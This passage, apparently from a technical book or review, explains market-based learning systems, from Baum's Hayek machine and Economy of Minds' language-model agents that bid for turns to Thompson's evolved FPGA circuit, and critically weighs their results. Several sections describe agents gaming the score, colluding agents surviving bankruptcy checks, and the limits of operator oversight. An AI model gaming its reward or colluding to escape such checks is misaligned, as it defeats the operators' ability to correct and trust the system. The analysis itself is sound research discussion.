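Eric Baum introduced the Hayek machine in the 1990s to close these loopholes, and he and Igor Durdanovic developed it further at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. The machine consists of many small programs, each with its own wealth. At any moment one program owns the whole "world", for example a puzzle, and only the owner can change it. Ownership passes between programs through a series of auctions.

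1. Every program runs on a copy of the world and returns a number, which serves as its estimate of how valuable the resulting state would be.
2. The program bids that number, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions. The first winner has no predecessor, so its payment goes to the world.
4. The new owner collects any reward that its actions earn, and then the winning bid in the next auction.

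Suppose programs A, B and C act in turn to solve a puzzle, with winning bids of 2, 5 and 8, and the solution earns a reward of 10.

| Program | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to the world | 5 from B | 3 |
| B | 5 to A | 8 from C | 3 |
| C | 8 to B | 10 from the world | 2 |

The gains add up to 8, which is the reward minus the opening bid. This holds for a chain of any length. If the program in position *i* bids *b*ᵢ and collects a reward *r*ᵢ, its gain before taxes and fees is

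*r*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ₊₁ − *b*ᵢ.

Adding up the gains cancels every payment between programs and leaves the total reward minus *b*₁.

A doesn't receive the reward directly, but it earns 3 because it leaves the puzzle in a state for which B will pay 5. If A had made the puzzle harder, so that no program bid more than 1 for the result, it would have lost 1. Each program's profit therefore depends on how useful its step was, and nobody has to trace the reward back through the chain. Better work also benefits earlier programs. If a newcomer can leave the puzzle in a state worth 9 to C, it can outbid B with an offer of 6 and still gain 3, and A then receives 6 instead of 5.

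Profits determine which programs multiply. Each program starts with a fixed sum, equal to the largest reward so far, which is enough for any sensible bid. A program with more than ten times this sum creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's starting sum. In return it receives a tenth of the copy's profits and a small fee. The system removes any program whose wealth falls below its starting sum and gives its remaining money to the program that created it. Programs also pay a tiny tax on every instruction they run, which puts slow programs at a disadvantage.

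Baum and Durdanovic base these rules on property rights and the conservation of money. The owner of the world can keep it at no cost by outbidding everyone else, because it pays itself. Whatever one program pays in a trade, another receives. If programs also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole economy earns from the world. Randomly generated programs do make unprofitable trades, but those that overpay go broke.

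Bryson doubted that bidding among modules would take less work than ranking them by hand, partly because the modules would need common terms for describing themselves. In the Hayek machine, money provides the common terms and selection adjusts the bids, so nobody has to rank the programs. However, every program must simulate its actions before one of them acts, which requires more computation. That is practical for a puzzle, but it would be slow or impossible in a world that a computer cannot easily simulate.

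### Cleaners, stackers and closers

The main test was Blocks World, a classic planning problem. Each instance has four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template, and the system has to build a copy of it on the second stack, moving one block at a time and using the last two stacks as working space. The system must then announce that it has finished. It earns *n* for a correct copy of an *n*-block template and nothing otherwise. With so little space, reaching a buried block can take a long series of moves, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

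The economy started from random code. In the best run, it learned to solve almost 90% of problems with three colours and templates 200 blocks high, and virtually all problems with 100 blocks. After about a week of training on a 450 MHz Pentium II, it could solve a new 200-block problem in a few seconds. Hundreds of programs acted in sequence, each making tens of moves, and the reward came only at the end.

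These runs gave the programs a function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy match the template. Nearly all the programs evolved bids that amounted to

*A* × NumCorrect + *B*,

with NumCorrect measured after the program's own moves. The constants *A* and *B* differed between programs, and there were three recognisable types. A few "cleaners" removed blocks from the copy and had a positive *B*. About a thousand "stackers" added blocks and had a small or negative *B*. "Closers" announced that the copy was finished, and their *B* was slightly higher than the stackers'.

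An example with invented numbers shows how the bids put these jobs in order. *A* is 1 for every program, and *B* is 0.5 for cleaners, 0 for stackers and 0.1 for closers. At first the four lowest blocks are right and a wrong one lies on top of them. No stacker can increase the count until that block is removed, so stackers bid 4, closers bid 4.1 and a cleaner wins with 4.5. After the cleaner removes the block, a stacker that can add three correct ones bids 7 and wins. Once the copy is complete, more stacking or cleaning would spoil it, so a closer wins. These roles are a clear example of emergent structure because nobody specified them.

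The strategy fails when the next block lies under five or ten others and no program can uncover it. This happens more often when there are more colours. With ten or twenty colours, the population grew to as many as 3,000 programs, and the economy learned to consistently solve problems of up to 50 blocks.

Other learning methods solved problems of at most eight blocks. A neural network that learned to estimate the value of positions reached eight with NumCorrect, but only four without it. Its task was also easier than the economy's, because an outside signal indicated when the copy was complete. Genetic programming, which selects and varies whole programs, used the same programming language as the economy and at best solved 70% of three-block problems and 30% of four-block ones.

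Baum and Durdanovic ran the competing methods themselves and do not report matched budgets for Blocks World, though a larger budget alone seems unlikely to close a gap of 8 to 200. The comparison covers only methods that learn. A planning program from 1998 solved a 100-block problem in 11 minutes, but it received the goal in advance, searched for a solution to each problem separately, and started with every block alone on the table.

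### How much did people supply?

People designed the reward, the programming language and the order of training. The language included instructions to look at a block, pick one up, put one down and announce completion. It was also typed, so a mutation could not produce a program that compared a colour with a number. Training began with one-block problems. The system moved up a level when the economy solved more than 75% of problems at the current level and more than 30% at the next, and moved down when results fell far enough.

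Much of the help came from the built-in count, NumCorrect. Without it, the economy evolved an approximate version that compared the two stacks height by height, and reached about 50 blocks. The exact version must also check that the stacks are not empty at that height, which requires several pieces of code to appear at once. The same obstacle arises with a memory store and a retriever, which must be found together because neither helps alone.

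Baum and Durdanovic got around this problem by adding an instruction that runs one of two pieces of code at random. A program that is right half the time earns a partial profit, so it may survive until a mutation replaces the random choice with the better piece of code. With this instruction, the economy consistently discovered the exact count. But the program it evolved to do the counting ran far more slowly than the built-in function, and after a week the economy could reliably solve only 20-block problems. That was still several times as many blocks as the rivals managed with NumCorrect.

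*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that an earlier version of the Hayek machine learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size, but it needed simple features and intermediate rewards to do so. The later version received a reward only for a finished copy, which makes credit assignment much harder.

### Rubik's cube and Rush Hour

When rewarded for each small cube it placed correctly in a fixed order, the economy learned to solve roughly half of a scrambled Rubik's cube. It placed about ten small cubes, or the first layer and two more. In another run, which rewarded only complete solutions, it solved 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. This second task may have been easier than it appears, because the paper does not specify which of two sets of moves the run used. In one set, many moves merely turn the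 whole cube, which would make a scramble of 20 moves fairly mild.

Every version stopped improving after a few days. As more of the cube is solved, making progress without undoing earlier work takes a longer sequence of moves, and a partly correct sequence earns nothing. The economy combined short pieces of code well but had no efficient way to find long ones.

Rush Hour is a sliding puzzle in which the player has to free a car from a traffic jam. It comes with 40 puzzles, and Baum and Durdanovic made easier ones for training by removing some of the cars. Over all its runs, the economy solved 15 of the original puzzles, but no single run solved more than nine at once. Genetic programming, with the same instructions and roughly the same running time, solved none. That result reflects how Baum and Durdanovic applied genetic programming more than any general limit of the method. In *GP-Rush*,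 Hauptman, Elyasaf and colleagues later found it very helpful on Rush Hour when they used it to evolve guidance for a conventional search program.

The record of one Rush Hour solution illustrates the payment rule. Four programs took part, and the reward was 13. The last program won two auctions in a row, so it paid itself for the second.

| Program | Paid for the world | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
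| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13 | −0.741 |

The gains add up to 6.251, which is again the reward minus the opening bid. A1198 bid too much and lost money on this puzzle, though it made a profit on others. Bids stayed low throughout on puzzles the economy failed to solve, so they were a fair guide to how close it was to a solution.

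The cube and Rush Hour runs also used "creators", programs that write or modify other programs and earn a share of their profits. They were an early attempt to let the system change its own procedure for improvement, as Hyperagents does. On Blocks World, an economy with creators did 30% to 50% better after a week than a control that discarded the programs they produced and used random mutants instead. But the creators took so long to run that the economy did no better than the simpler version without them.

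### Changing the rules of exchange

Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke their rules to test whether they mattered. In some runs, new programs arrived with money from outside the economy. In others, a bug let programs create money. Each time, selection favoured programs that obtained the extra money, and cooperation on the puzzles disappeared. This is score gaming, with wealth as the score. The economy also collapsed, into nearly random programs, when a tax above about one hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction drained too much money from it.

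Another control changed only how the winner was chosen. The winner was drawn at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. These runs never got past six-block problems, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

A calculation suggests why such a modest change does so much damage. Suppose B paid 5 for the world and improved it, so that one program now bids 8 while 999 others bid 2. In an ordinary auction, B receives 8. In the lottery, the high bidder has only an 8 in 2,006 chance of winning, or 0.4%, and B receives about 2 on average. B goes broke even though its work was useful. It also can't count on keeping the world by outbidding the rest, because a high bid no longer guarantees a win.

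These experiments are good evidence that the payment rules, and not just a large population of programs, produced the long chains. The evidence is stronger for the lottery than for the created money, because Baum and Durdanovic describe the effects of the created money without giving scores.

The designer of a Hayek machine sets the reward, the tax, the available instructions and the terms of trade, and the programs adapt to them, whereas an engineer can change a hand-built agent's planner directly. Some prohibitions are easy to enforce through these settings and the rules of the world. For example, no program can move a block from the template, because the world does not allow it. But the designer could not directly require only the cleaners to avoid the fourth stack, because "cleaner" is a label that people attached to some programs afterwards. Editing the cleaners by hand would not last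 either, since their mutated descendants could go back to using that stack.

A designer can at least keep the set of programs fixed after training by switching off the creation of new ones. The economy performed better when it stopped creating programs, because new ones often won an auction and then ruined a solution.

### Readable and unreadable versions

Whether people could understand the evolved programs depended largely on the language they were written in. Hayek2, an earlier version, used a language similar to assembler, the low-level code that controls a processor. Baum and Durdanovic call its programs incomprehensible and ineffective. In Hayek3, the version that solved the 200-block problems, programs were nested expressions built from meaningful operations such as "look at this block". Many were still complicated, but Maple, an algebra program, reduced the bids to the simple formula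 with *A* and *B*. That let the researchers identify the three types and explain why each won when it did.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the language, because an economy that fails to solve problems has less strategy to explain. Even in Hayek3, some creators remained hard to understand. Readability also seems to have depended on NumCorrect, a concept that people had named and supplied. With it, a thousand programs could be described by one formula and three roles, so a reader had to learn far less than the number of programs suggests.

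Hayek4 used another language, in which a program matches patterns in a line of text that describes the stacks. According to Baum and Durdanovic, Hayek4 evolved a general solver for Blocks World problems of any size. The solver has only five rules, each of which fits on one line.

Kwee and colleagues could not repeat that success when they rebuilt Hayek4. Left to find a solver by itself, their economy typically stalled at stacks five blocks high. When they installed the five rules by hand, it was building stacks 30 blocks high within 1,000 problems. They had made some changes, such as giving each program one rule instead of several, so this was not an exact replication. But they found the system difficult to reproduce and called keeping it stable "an art", whereas Baum and Durdanovic had described Hayek3 as largely insensitive to its settings.

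The rebuilt economy did better on a small maze with two places that looked identical but required opposite moves. Kwee and colleagues added one bit of memory that the programs could read and write. After about 1,000 attempts, the economy had learned to set the bit on the way to each place and use it to choose the right move. The population exceeded 1,000 programs at times, but only eight remained at the end.

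In his later work, Baum gave people a larger role. *Project to Build Programs that Understand* outlines a design tool in which people guide the system as it writes code.

### When is an honest bid the best bid?

Baum recognised that the economy would act optimally if every program bid the true value of its action, meaning the total reward to expect if everything afterwards went as well as possible. But the Hayek machine gives programs a reason to bid less. If winning is worth 8 to a program and the next-highest bid is 5, it makes more money by bidding 5.10 than 8. The previous owner then receives too little for its work. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) state in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that nobody had proved that the earlier bidding schemes would lead the whole system to its best behaviour.

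They replaced the auction with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The program in the example pays 5 whether it bids 6 or 8, so it gains nothing by understating the value, and it risks losing a profitable purchase if a rival bids 7. If it bids more than 8, it may have to pay more than the world is worth to it. The winner's gain is

*r* + *γb*′ − *p*,

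where *r* is the immediate reward, *b*′ is the highest bid in the next auction, *p* is the second-highest bid in the current one and *γ* is a factor that reduces the weight of later income.

This change alone breaks the conservation of money, because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. A program could bid 100 for a world worth 8, pay 5 and leave the seller with 100. Chang and colleagues call the result a market bubble. They prevent it by including at least two copies of every program. The copies value the world equally, so when they bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same and the buyer pays what the seller receives.

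They prove that, under these rules, the whole system acts optimally when every program bids honestly, and that honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no program can do better by changing only its own bids. In the chain of A, B and C, if success were certain and later income counted in full, all three would bid 10 and none would make a profit. The rebuilt Hayek4 reached a similar result in the maze, where every program ended up bidding the full reward of 100.

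The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning will reach it, and bad equilibria can exist too. Suppose there are two programs without copies, and winning is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid, so the first keeps winning even though winning is worth more to the second. Copies make this less likely because they compete with each other.

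Chang and colleagues tested the idea on a row of six positions, with a reward only for reaching the far end. Societies without copies failed to learn the best route. With copies, the programs learned it fastest, of the rules tested, when the seller received exactly what the buyer paid. In a second experiment, the programs chose among ready-made skills in a two-room maze. When the reward moved from one goal to the other, they adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

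In all this work the set of actions was fixed, and training changed only the bids. The proof therefore covers how the market chooses among existing programs, but not how new ones are created, which is where the Hayek machine got stuck on Rubik's cube.

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) propose loosening the rule that one program must own everything. They call the Hayek machine a "deep" market because a single item passes through a long series of owners. In a "wide" market, the state of the world consists of separate goods, and many programs can each buy, transform and sell a few of them at the same time. On a software project, for example, one program might own the tests and another the documentation, and neither would have to estimate the value of the whole project.

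Prices are harder to set in a wide market. Two goods may be useful to a program only together, and finding prices that work for every program is then often computationally intractable. Property rights are also harder to define when programs can see only part of the world. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some method handles these problems, and they give no experimental results.

They also prove that a deep market can carry out the same calculation as a simple neural network, with each layer acting as a trader. In the proof, only traders that already have the right settings receive money, so it does not show that trading would find those settings. They concede that trying out traders blindly is less efficient than ordinary training, which calculates which way to adjust each setting, and they leave proofs of convergence to future work. More immediately, they suggest using language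 models as the traders, as Qi, Qu and colleagues do in *Economy of Minds*.

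## Economy of Minds: an economy of language-model agents

The traders in the Hayek machine were short programs. In Economy of Minds, which Qi and colleagues released in June 2026, they are prompts for a language model. All the agents share one frozen model, so training changes the prompts but never the model's parameters. Each agent has four parts:

- a **wake-up condition**, a prompt that asks the model whether this agent should act in the current state of the task
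- an **action prompt**, which tells the model what to do if the agent wins the auction
- a **bid**, which stays the same for the agent's whole life
- its **wealth**.

At each step, the model checks every agent's wake-up condition. The highest bidder among the agents that wake up then acts and pays its bid to the previous winner, as in the Hayek machine. The last agent to act collects the reward for the finished task.

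Suppose a planner bids 1, an executor 2 and a verifier 3, and they act in that order on a maths problem with a reward of 5. If the answer is right, the planner and the executor each gain 1 and the verifier gains 2. If a bad plan leads to a wrong answer, the verifier loses 3, but the planner and the executor still gain 1 each. A program in the Hayek machine could bid less for a bad state, because it worked out a new bid each time. An agent with a fixed bid can respond to a bad state only by not waking up, so the payments assign credit well only if the wake-up prompts enable agents to recognise bad work.

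Fixed bids save computation because no agent has to try out its action before the auction. But every wake-up check is a call to the model, so a ten-step run with 12 agents needs up to 120 checks for ten actions.

### Newcomers, rent and bankruptcy

A new agent receives its bid the first time it wakes up. If *C* is the set of other agents awake at that moment, the newcomer's bid is

*b* = max(bids in *C*) + *ε*,

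where *ε* is a small positive premium. If nobody else is awake, the bid is just *ε*. The newcomer always wins this auction, so the system tests it at least once.

Agents pay rent at regular intervals, which gradually removes those that never earn anything. When an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system deletes it, restores the survivors' money and runs the task again, up to a set number of trials. It may then add a mutated copy of the richest agent, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or an amended version of the bankrupt one, which they call exploration. The system also adds new agents periodically, within limits on the population's size. During testing, all of this stops and the auction only decides which agent acts.

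The newcomer rule can replace a good agent with a worse one. Suppose an executor bids 2 and its work brings in 3 on average. A newcomer bids 2.1 for the same job and brings in 2.4. The newcomer makes a profit of 0.3 each time, so it keeps winning. The better executor cannot raise its bid and slowly loses its money to rent.

Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up within one premium of the most that any agent could earn there. One condition is that whenever bids are too low, a nearly optimal newcomer has some chance of appearing. The proof therefore does not address the problem that stopped the Hayek machine on Rubik's cube, where the economy could not find good new programs. Convergence may also be slow. If a state is worth 10, bids start at 1 and each newcomer adds a premium of 0.1, the bids need 90 successive newcomers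 to reach the right value, whereas the record of one 30-episode run lists eight mutations.

The developers also tried bids written by the model, a single bid shared by all agents, and bids proportional to wealth. They report that the fixed rule worked best.

### Partial agents against complete agents

Qi and colleagues call an agent "partial" when its abilities do not cover the whole task, for example because it has only one tool, a narrow role or a short output limit. A "complete" agent has every tool and can attempt the whole task. They test whether an economy of partial agents can match a complete one.

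The experiments used five kinds of task. MATH contains competition problems at five levels of difficulty, Finance-Agent-Bench contains questions about company filings, and FrontierScience-Research contains open-ended scientific problems. In accelerator design, the agents arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on a chip, and the score is energy used multiplied by time taken. In Cloudcast, the agents improve a program that sends data between cloud regions at the lowest possible cost. Lower scores are better on the last two tasks.

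| Task and model | Tasks and runs | Economy of Minds | Complete agents | Other baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 training problems | 57.0% | 51.9% | – |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 100 training problems | 45.1% | 44.3% | – |
| Finance-Agent-Bench | 30 training, 20 test | 60.0% | 45.0% (ReAct), 50.0% (Group-Evolving Agents) | 50.0% (agents that debate) |
| FrontierScience-Research, Gemini-3-Flash | 40 training, 20 test | 20.0% | 5.0% (Group-Evolving Agents) | – |
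| Accelerator design, Gemma-4-31B | 24 layers of the network | 39.3 | 43.1 (ReAct) | 80.2 (DOSA, a conventional search) |
| Cloudcast, GPT-5-mini | 3 attempts of 30 episodes | $657 | $930 (OpenEvolve, an evolutionary program search) | $999 (best of 30 runs without evolution) |

The 57.0% on MATH appears to come from the best run. The main results list it with 3.36 in parentheses, as if it were a mean with a measure of spread, but the ablation results give 57.0% as the best and 43.9% as the mean. That mean is eight points below the complete agent's 51.9%, which is an officially reported figure and not a result from the same experiment, so the prompts and test conditions may have differed.

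Training greatly improved the partial agents, which started at 15.9%. But Llama could already solve about half the problems when allowed to write a full solution. The partial agents were limited to 64 to 256 tokens per turn, and on average the economy recovered most, but not all, of the performance lost to the restrictions.

Across the checkpoints saved during training, the economy's mean score on FrontierScience was 8.5% and its best was 20.0%, compared with 1.8% and 5.0% for Group-Evolving Agents. With 20 test problems, 20.0% is four correct answers and 5.0% is one. If ten checkpoints each had a true success rate of 8.5% and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would solve four or more problems would be about 60%. The means are therefore the better comparison, and they still favour the economy, which solved an average of 1.7 problems compared with 0.4 for Group-Evolving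 Agents.

The finance test also had only 20 questions, so the economy answered three more correctly than ReAct and two more than Group-Evolving Agents. In the ablation results, the economy's mean score was 52.5% rather than 60.0%, which reduces its lead over Group-Evolving Agents to half a question.

In accelerator design, the economy scored 9% better than a complete agent with the same model. The complete agent achieved more than 90% of the economy's improvement over DOSA, so that share came from using a language model for the search, not from the market.

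### How strong is the Cloudcast result?

The economy's three Cloudcast attempts averaged $673, so its advantage over OpenEvolve did not depend on one lucky run. But OpenEvolve seems to be a weak baseline on this task. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran several methods three times each for 100 iterations with GPT-5, a stronger model. OpenEvolve averaged $852, while GEPA, another search method, averaged $690 and reached $646 in its best run. The best human design cost $626. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) reports that GEPA and two other methods reached about $618, and that OpenEvolve again did far worse.

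These comparisons are rough because the starting programs and models differed. An average of $673 with GPT-5-mini still looks good, but it isn't evidence that a market beats the best alternative searches.

The budgets are also hard to compare. OpenEvolve ran for 300 iterations and the economy for 30 episodes, but one episode can contain many actions. One episode had 22 steps, four of them by the agent that calls for a score, and each step also required a round of wake-up checks. Qi and colleagues report that OpenEvolve took longer, but a longer run doesn't necessarily use more computation. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), which describes the Cloudcast task, reports that a 100-iteration OpenEvolve run costs less than $10, so comparing the methods in dollars should be affordable.

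A fair test would give each method the same model and the same budget, including the wake-up checks. It would choose a checkpoint on separate validation tasks and report the average of several independent runs on held-out tasks. It would also include a fixed team of planner, executor and verifier whose prompts improve through ordinary score-based selection, to show whether the auctions and payments help beyond the effect of better prompts. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the researchers plan to compare a larger group of agents with a stronger model, and with a single model given more time per problem, at equal computing budgets.

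### Bids that agents learn

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that the agents in Economy of Minds "are not economic actors", because they do not adjust their behaviour to earn more. The language models in Gemp and colleagues' market also stay frozen, but each agent has a small neural network that learns what a state is worth and how far below that value to bid.

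In one test of Economy of Minds, agents with access to different document collections competed to supply evidence for an answer. Over five trials, a market using a small Gemini model succeeded on 73.4% of tasks at 0.10 cents per task. A single ReAct agent succeeded on 48.4% at 0.03 cents with the same model, and on 78.8% at 1.06 cents with a larger Gemini model. Unlike the single agents, the market had a practice phase on earlier tasks. It was also only partly decentralised, because a central model rated each agent's relevance. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different passages, the market scored 85.0% and the single agent with the same model scored 84.8%.

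Learning to bid carries risks. When Gemp and colleagues used a different learning algorithm in the document market, success fell from 73.4% to 40.0%. In a simulated chain of translators, the market collapsed if only one agent could do each step. The lone buyer offered almost nothing, so earlier agents could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. Having several agents compete for each step prevented the collapse. Economy of Minds may have a similar weakness, because a newcomer that is the only agent to wake up bids only *ε* and pays the previous agent almost nothing.

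### Which parts of the economy mattered?

Qi and colleagues changed the rent and the rewards on MATH and removed parts of the system on the finance benchmark. The results are percentages.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH:** original | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| Ten times the rent | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| One-fifth of the reward | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| Four times the reward | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| **Finance:** full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
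| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No exploration | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| No exploitation | 33.5 | 60.0 |

On MATH, the changes lowered the mean by only two to five points. The original system's best run scored 57.0%, which is 13 points above its mean. The gap in the other versions is five or six points, so the 57.0% run looks unusually lucky. In a test of training order, agents that trained from easy to hard problems finished at about 57%, and agents that trained in reverse finished at about 47%. This difference may also be due to luck, because even 47% is above the original system's mean.

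On finance, removing the auction lowered the mean score by 4.5 points, less than one question on a 20-question test. The "best" score of 58.5% is puzzling, because a single test of 20 questions marked right or wrong can only give multiples of five. Removing either source of new agents lowered scores far more. Without exploration, the mean was 26.0%, well below the 45.0% that the starting population scored before any training. A possible reason is that each agent had only one tool. If the only agent able to search company filings went bankrupt and the system did not replace it properly, the others could not do its job. In that case, the ablation shows that bankruptcy is harmful without suitable replacements, but it does not measure how much exploration adds to a stable team.

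On Cloudcast, the baseline that took the best of 30 runs had a poor result of $999, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the lack of a market. But each episode of their economy started from the last working program, so improvements accumulated. If the 30 baseline runs all started from the original program, the economy's better result could come from saving the code between episodes.

### How one workflow became shorter

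The scientific problems provide the clearest record of a changing workflow. The founding executor had four general instructions, such as to show its algebra and check its units. After five generations of mutation, its descendants had eight more specific ones, including to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns, look for symmetries and, where possible, substitute the result back into the original equations.

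In episode 11, a problem about a superconducting device, the auctions produced a ten-step workflow: literature, planner, executor, verifier, executor, verifier, planner, executor, verifier, answer. In episode 33, a problem about purifying a protein, a three-step workflow (planner, executor, answer) was enough for full marks. Verifiers and literature agents were still in the population, but their wake-up checks returned "no". Qi and colleagues explain that the executor had taken over much of the checking, which left less for a separate verifier to do.

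This explanation is plausible, but some evidence in the record counts against it. Episode 8 used the same three steps before the executor's first major mutation, which drew on that episode. Episode 36, near the end, again took ten steps. Workflow length may therefore depend more on the problem than on the executor's training. Running the original and the evolved executor on the same problems, with the other agents unchanged, would separate the two effects. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not a controlled test of individual instructions.

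### How much of the structure was emergent?

People designed most of the division of labour. The MATH population started with planners, executors and verifiers, and the scientific population added agents for literature and final answers. Cloudcast started with six roles: reader, planner, implementer, builder, evaluator and finalizer. Some prompts also specified the order of work, such as the one instructing the founding evaluator to wake up whenever the implementer had written new code. Fixed rules further limited which agents could act. For example, only finalizers could bid near the end of a Cloudcast episode, and agents with the same role could not act twice in a row on the scientific problems.

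By comparison, the Hayek machine's cleaners, stackers and closers developed from random code, although people supplied the count of correct blocks. In Economy of Minds, the emergent structure is mainly the exact sequence of turns, the number of agents in each role and the habits that mutation added to their prompts. To test whether the market can create roles, researchers would have to start the agents with identical, general prompts and see whether they specialise.

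Qi and colleagues tested whether a generalist would take over by adding an agent with all four finance tools to the usual specialists. The number of generalists rose briefly but soon fell back to one, while the agents for company filings and web searches grew to between five and eight each. Qi and colleagues argue that specialists win because mutation can refine a narrow prompt, whereas a generalist's prompt fills up with broad cautions. Another possible explanation is the newcomer rule, which lets each new specialist outbid every agent awake at its first auction, including the generalist, whether or not it does better work. Population counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

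In accelerator design, the agents repeatedly arrived at an efficient pattern that keeps partial results in fast on-chip memory. Nobody had given them this pattern or specifically rewarded it. But hardware engineers already knew it, so the model may have learned it from its training data.

### What an operator can inspect and change

An operator can read every agent's prompts in plain English, along with its bid, wealth and ancestry, and can see which agent acted at each step. Qi and colleagues provide a replay of a Cloudcast run with this information, which makes some changes easy to follow. Early in the run, the evaluator used its limited scoring calls on programs that had not improved. A mutation then changed its prompt to call for lightweight checks first and a scoring request only if an improvement seemed likely. An operator can read both versions of the prompt and the reason for the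 change.

An agent's wealth is harder to interpret. A planner may be rich because it writes good plans, or only because it acts before an executor with a high fixed bid. A fixed bid also doesn't reflect how confident an agent is in a particular case. To find out whether a planner's wealth comes from good plans, an operator would have to replace the planner and run the same tasks again.

The operator can change the rent, the rewards, the birth rate and the size of the population, or freeze the population. As in the Hayek machine, these settings influence behaviour only indirectly, and their effects are hard to predict. On MATH, both raising and lowering the reward reduced the average score. As with coding agents, rules enforced in code are more dependable. For example, code can stop the answer agent from bidding until a verifier has acted.

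Admitting one new agent can alter the whole workflow. The new agent wins its first auction and may then displace an experienced agent whenever both wake up. Its work also changes the other agents' input, and so which of them wake up next. Even when the prompts and bids are frozen, the model still decides whether each agent wakes up. An operator can therefore know which agent would win among a given set of awake agents without knowing which agents will wake up.

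Bankruptcy gives limited protection against harmful agents. Qi and colleagues prove that an agent that keeps paying more than it earns will eventually disappear, but they note that colluding agents can survive if the group does not lose money overall. Their definition of a malicious agent covers only overbidding. An agent that games the score raises its own income, so it would survive and, if it became the richest, supply the prompt for new agents.

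## Evolved circuits and networks: when selection yields readable parts

The agents in Economy of Minds are English prompts, and searches over harnesses produce ordinary program code, so a person can at least read the parts. But selection can also produce a system that puzzles even someone who has its complete plan. A well-known example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996.

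### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change by writing to its memory. The search controlled a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours.

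The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, but this circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

A string of 1,800 bits specified all 100 cells. The search began with 50 random strings and repeated three steps.

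1. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
2. It scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others, mostly from high-ranking parents, by recombining strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

Running 5,000 generations meant 250,000 five-second tests, or about two weeks of testing. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and from about generation 4,100 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

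The score needed careful design. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search failed because the scores did not reflect small improvements. With the voltage score, small measurement effects gave some credit to circuits that only copied their input, and the search stopped improving once it reached them. Thompson corrected the formula so that copying received no credit.

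### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson had the full wiring diagram, so he could trace every path to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. A program then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. In one case, no neighbour used the cell's result, yet holding that result constant made the circuit perform much worse. The cell must have influenced others by a route the diagram does not show. Thompson suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

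Other cells had effects too small for the program to detect individually, but holding all of them constant noticeably damaged the circuit. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch occasional errors. Engineers can similarly miss combined effects when they remove an agent's components one at a time.

The diagram was inadequate because it described the cells as logic gates. A gate is a small group of transistors that behaves like logic only when engineers connect it in certain ways. Engineers follow these restrictions because nobody could design a chip by calculating all its physics. They divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact and repeat this at higher levels. Selection needed no such restrictions because it depended only on how well each circuit performed. The evolved circuit probably used less silicon than a human design would have,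 though Thompson admits that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked over the range of about 10°C, centred on 31°C, in which the population had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones.

He then loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The score of the best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. The rest of the population was therefore useful as a reserve. Thompson expected similar trouble on a second chip of the same type, but he used only one chip in this experiment. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that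 selection could favour circuits that tolerate these differences.

### Satisfying the score and missing the purpose

Thompson noticed the problem with input-copying circuits in time to correct it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects many similar stories from researchers.

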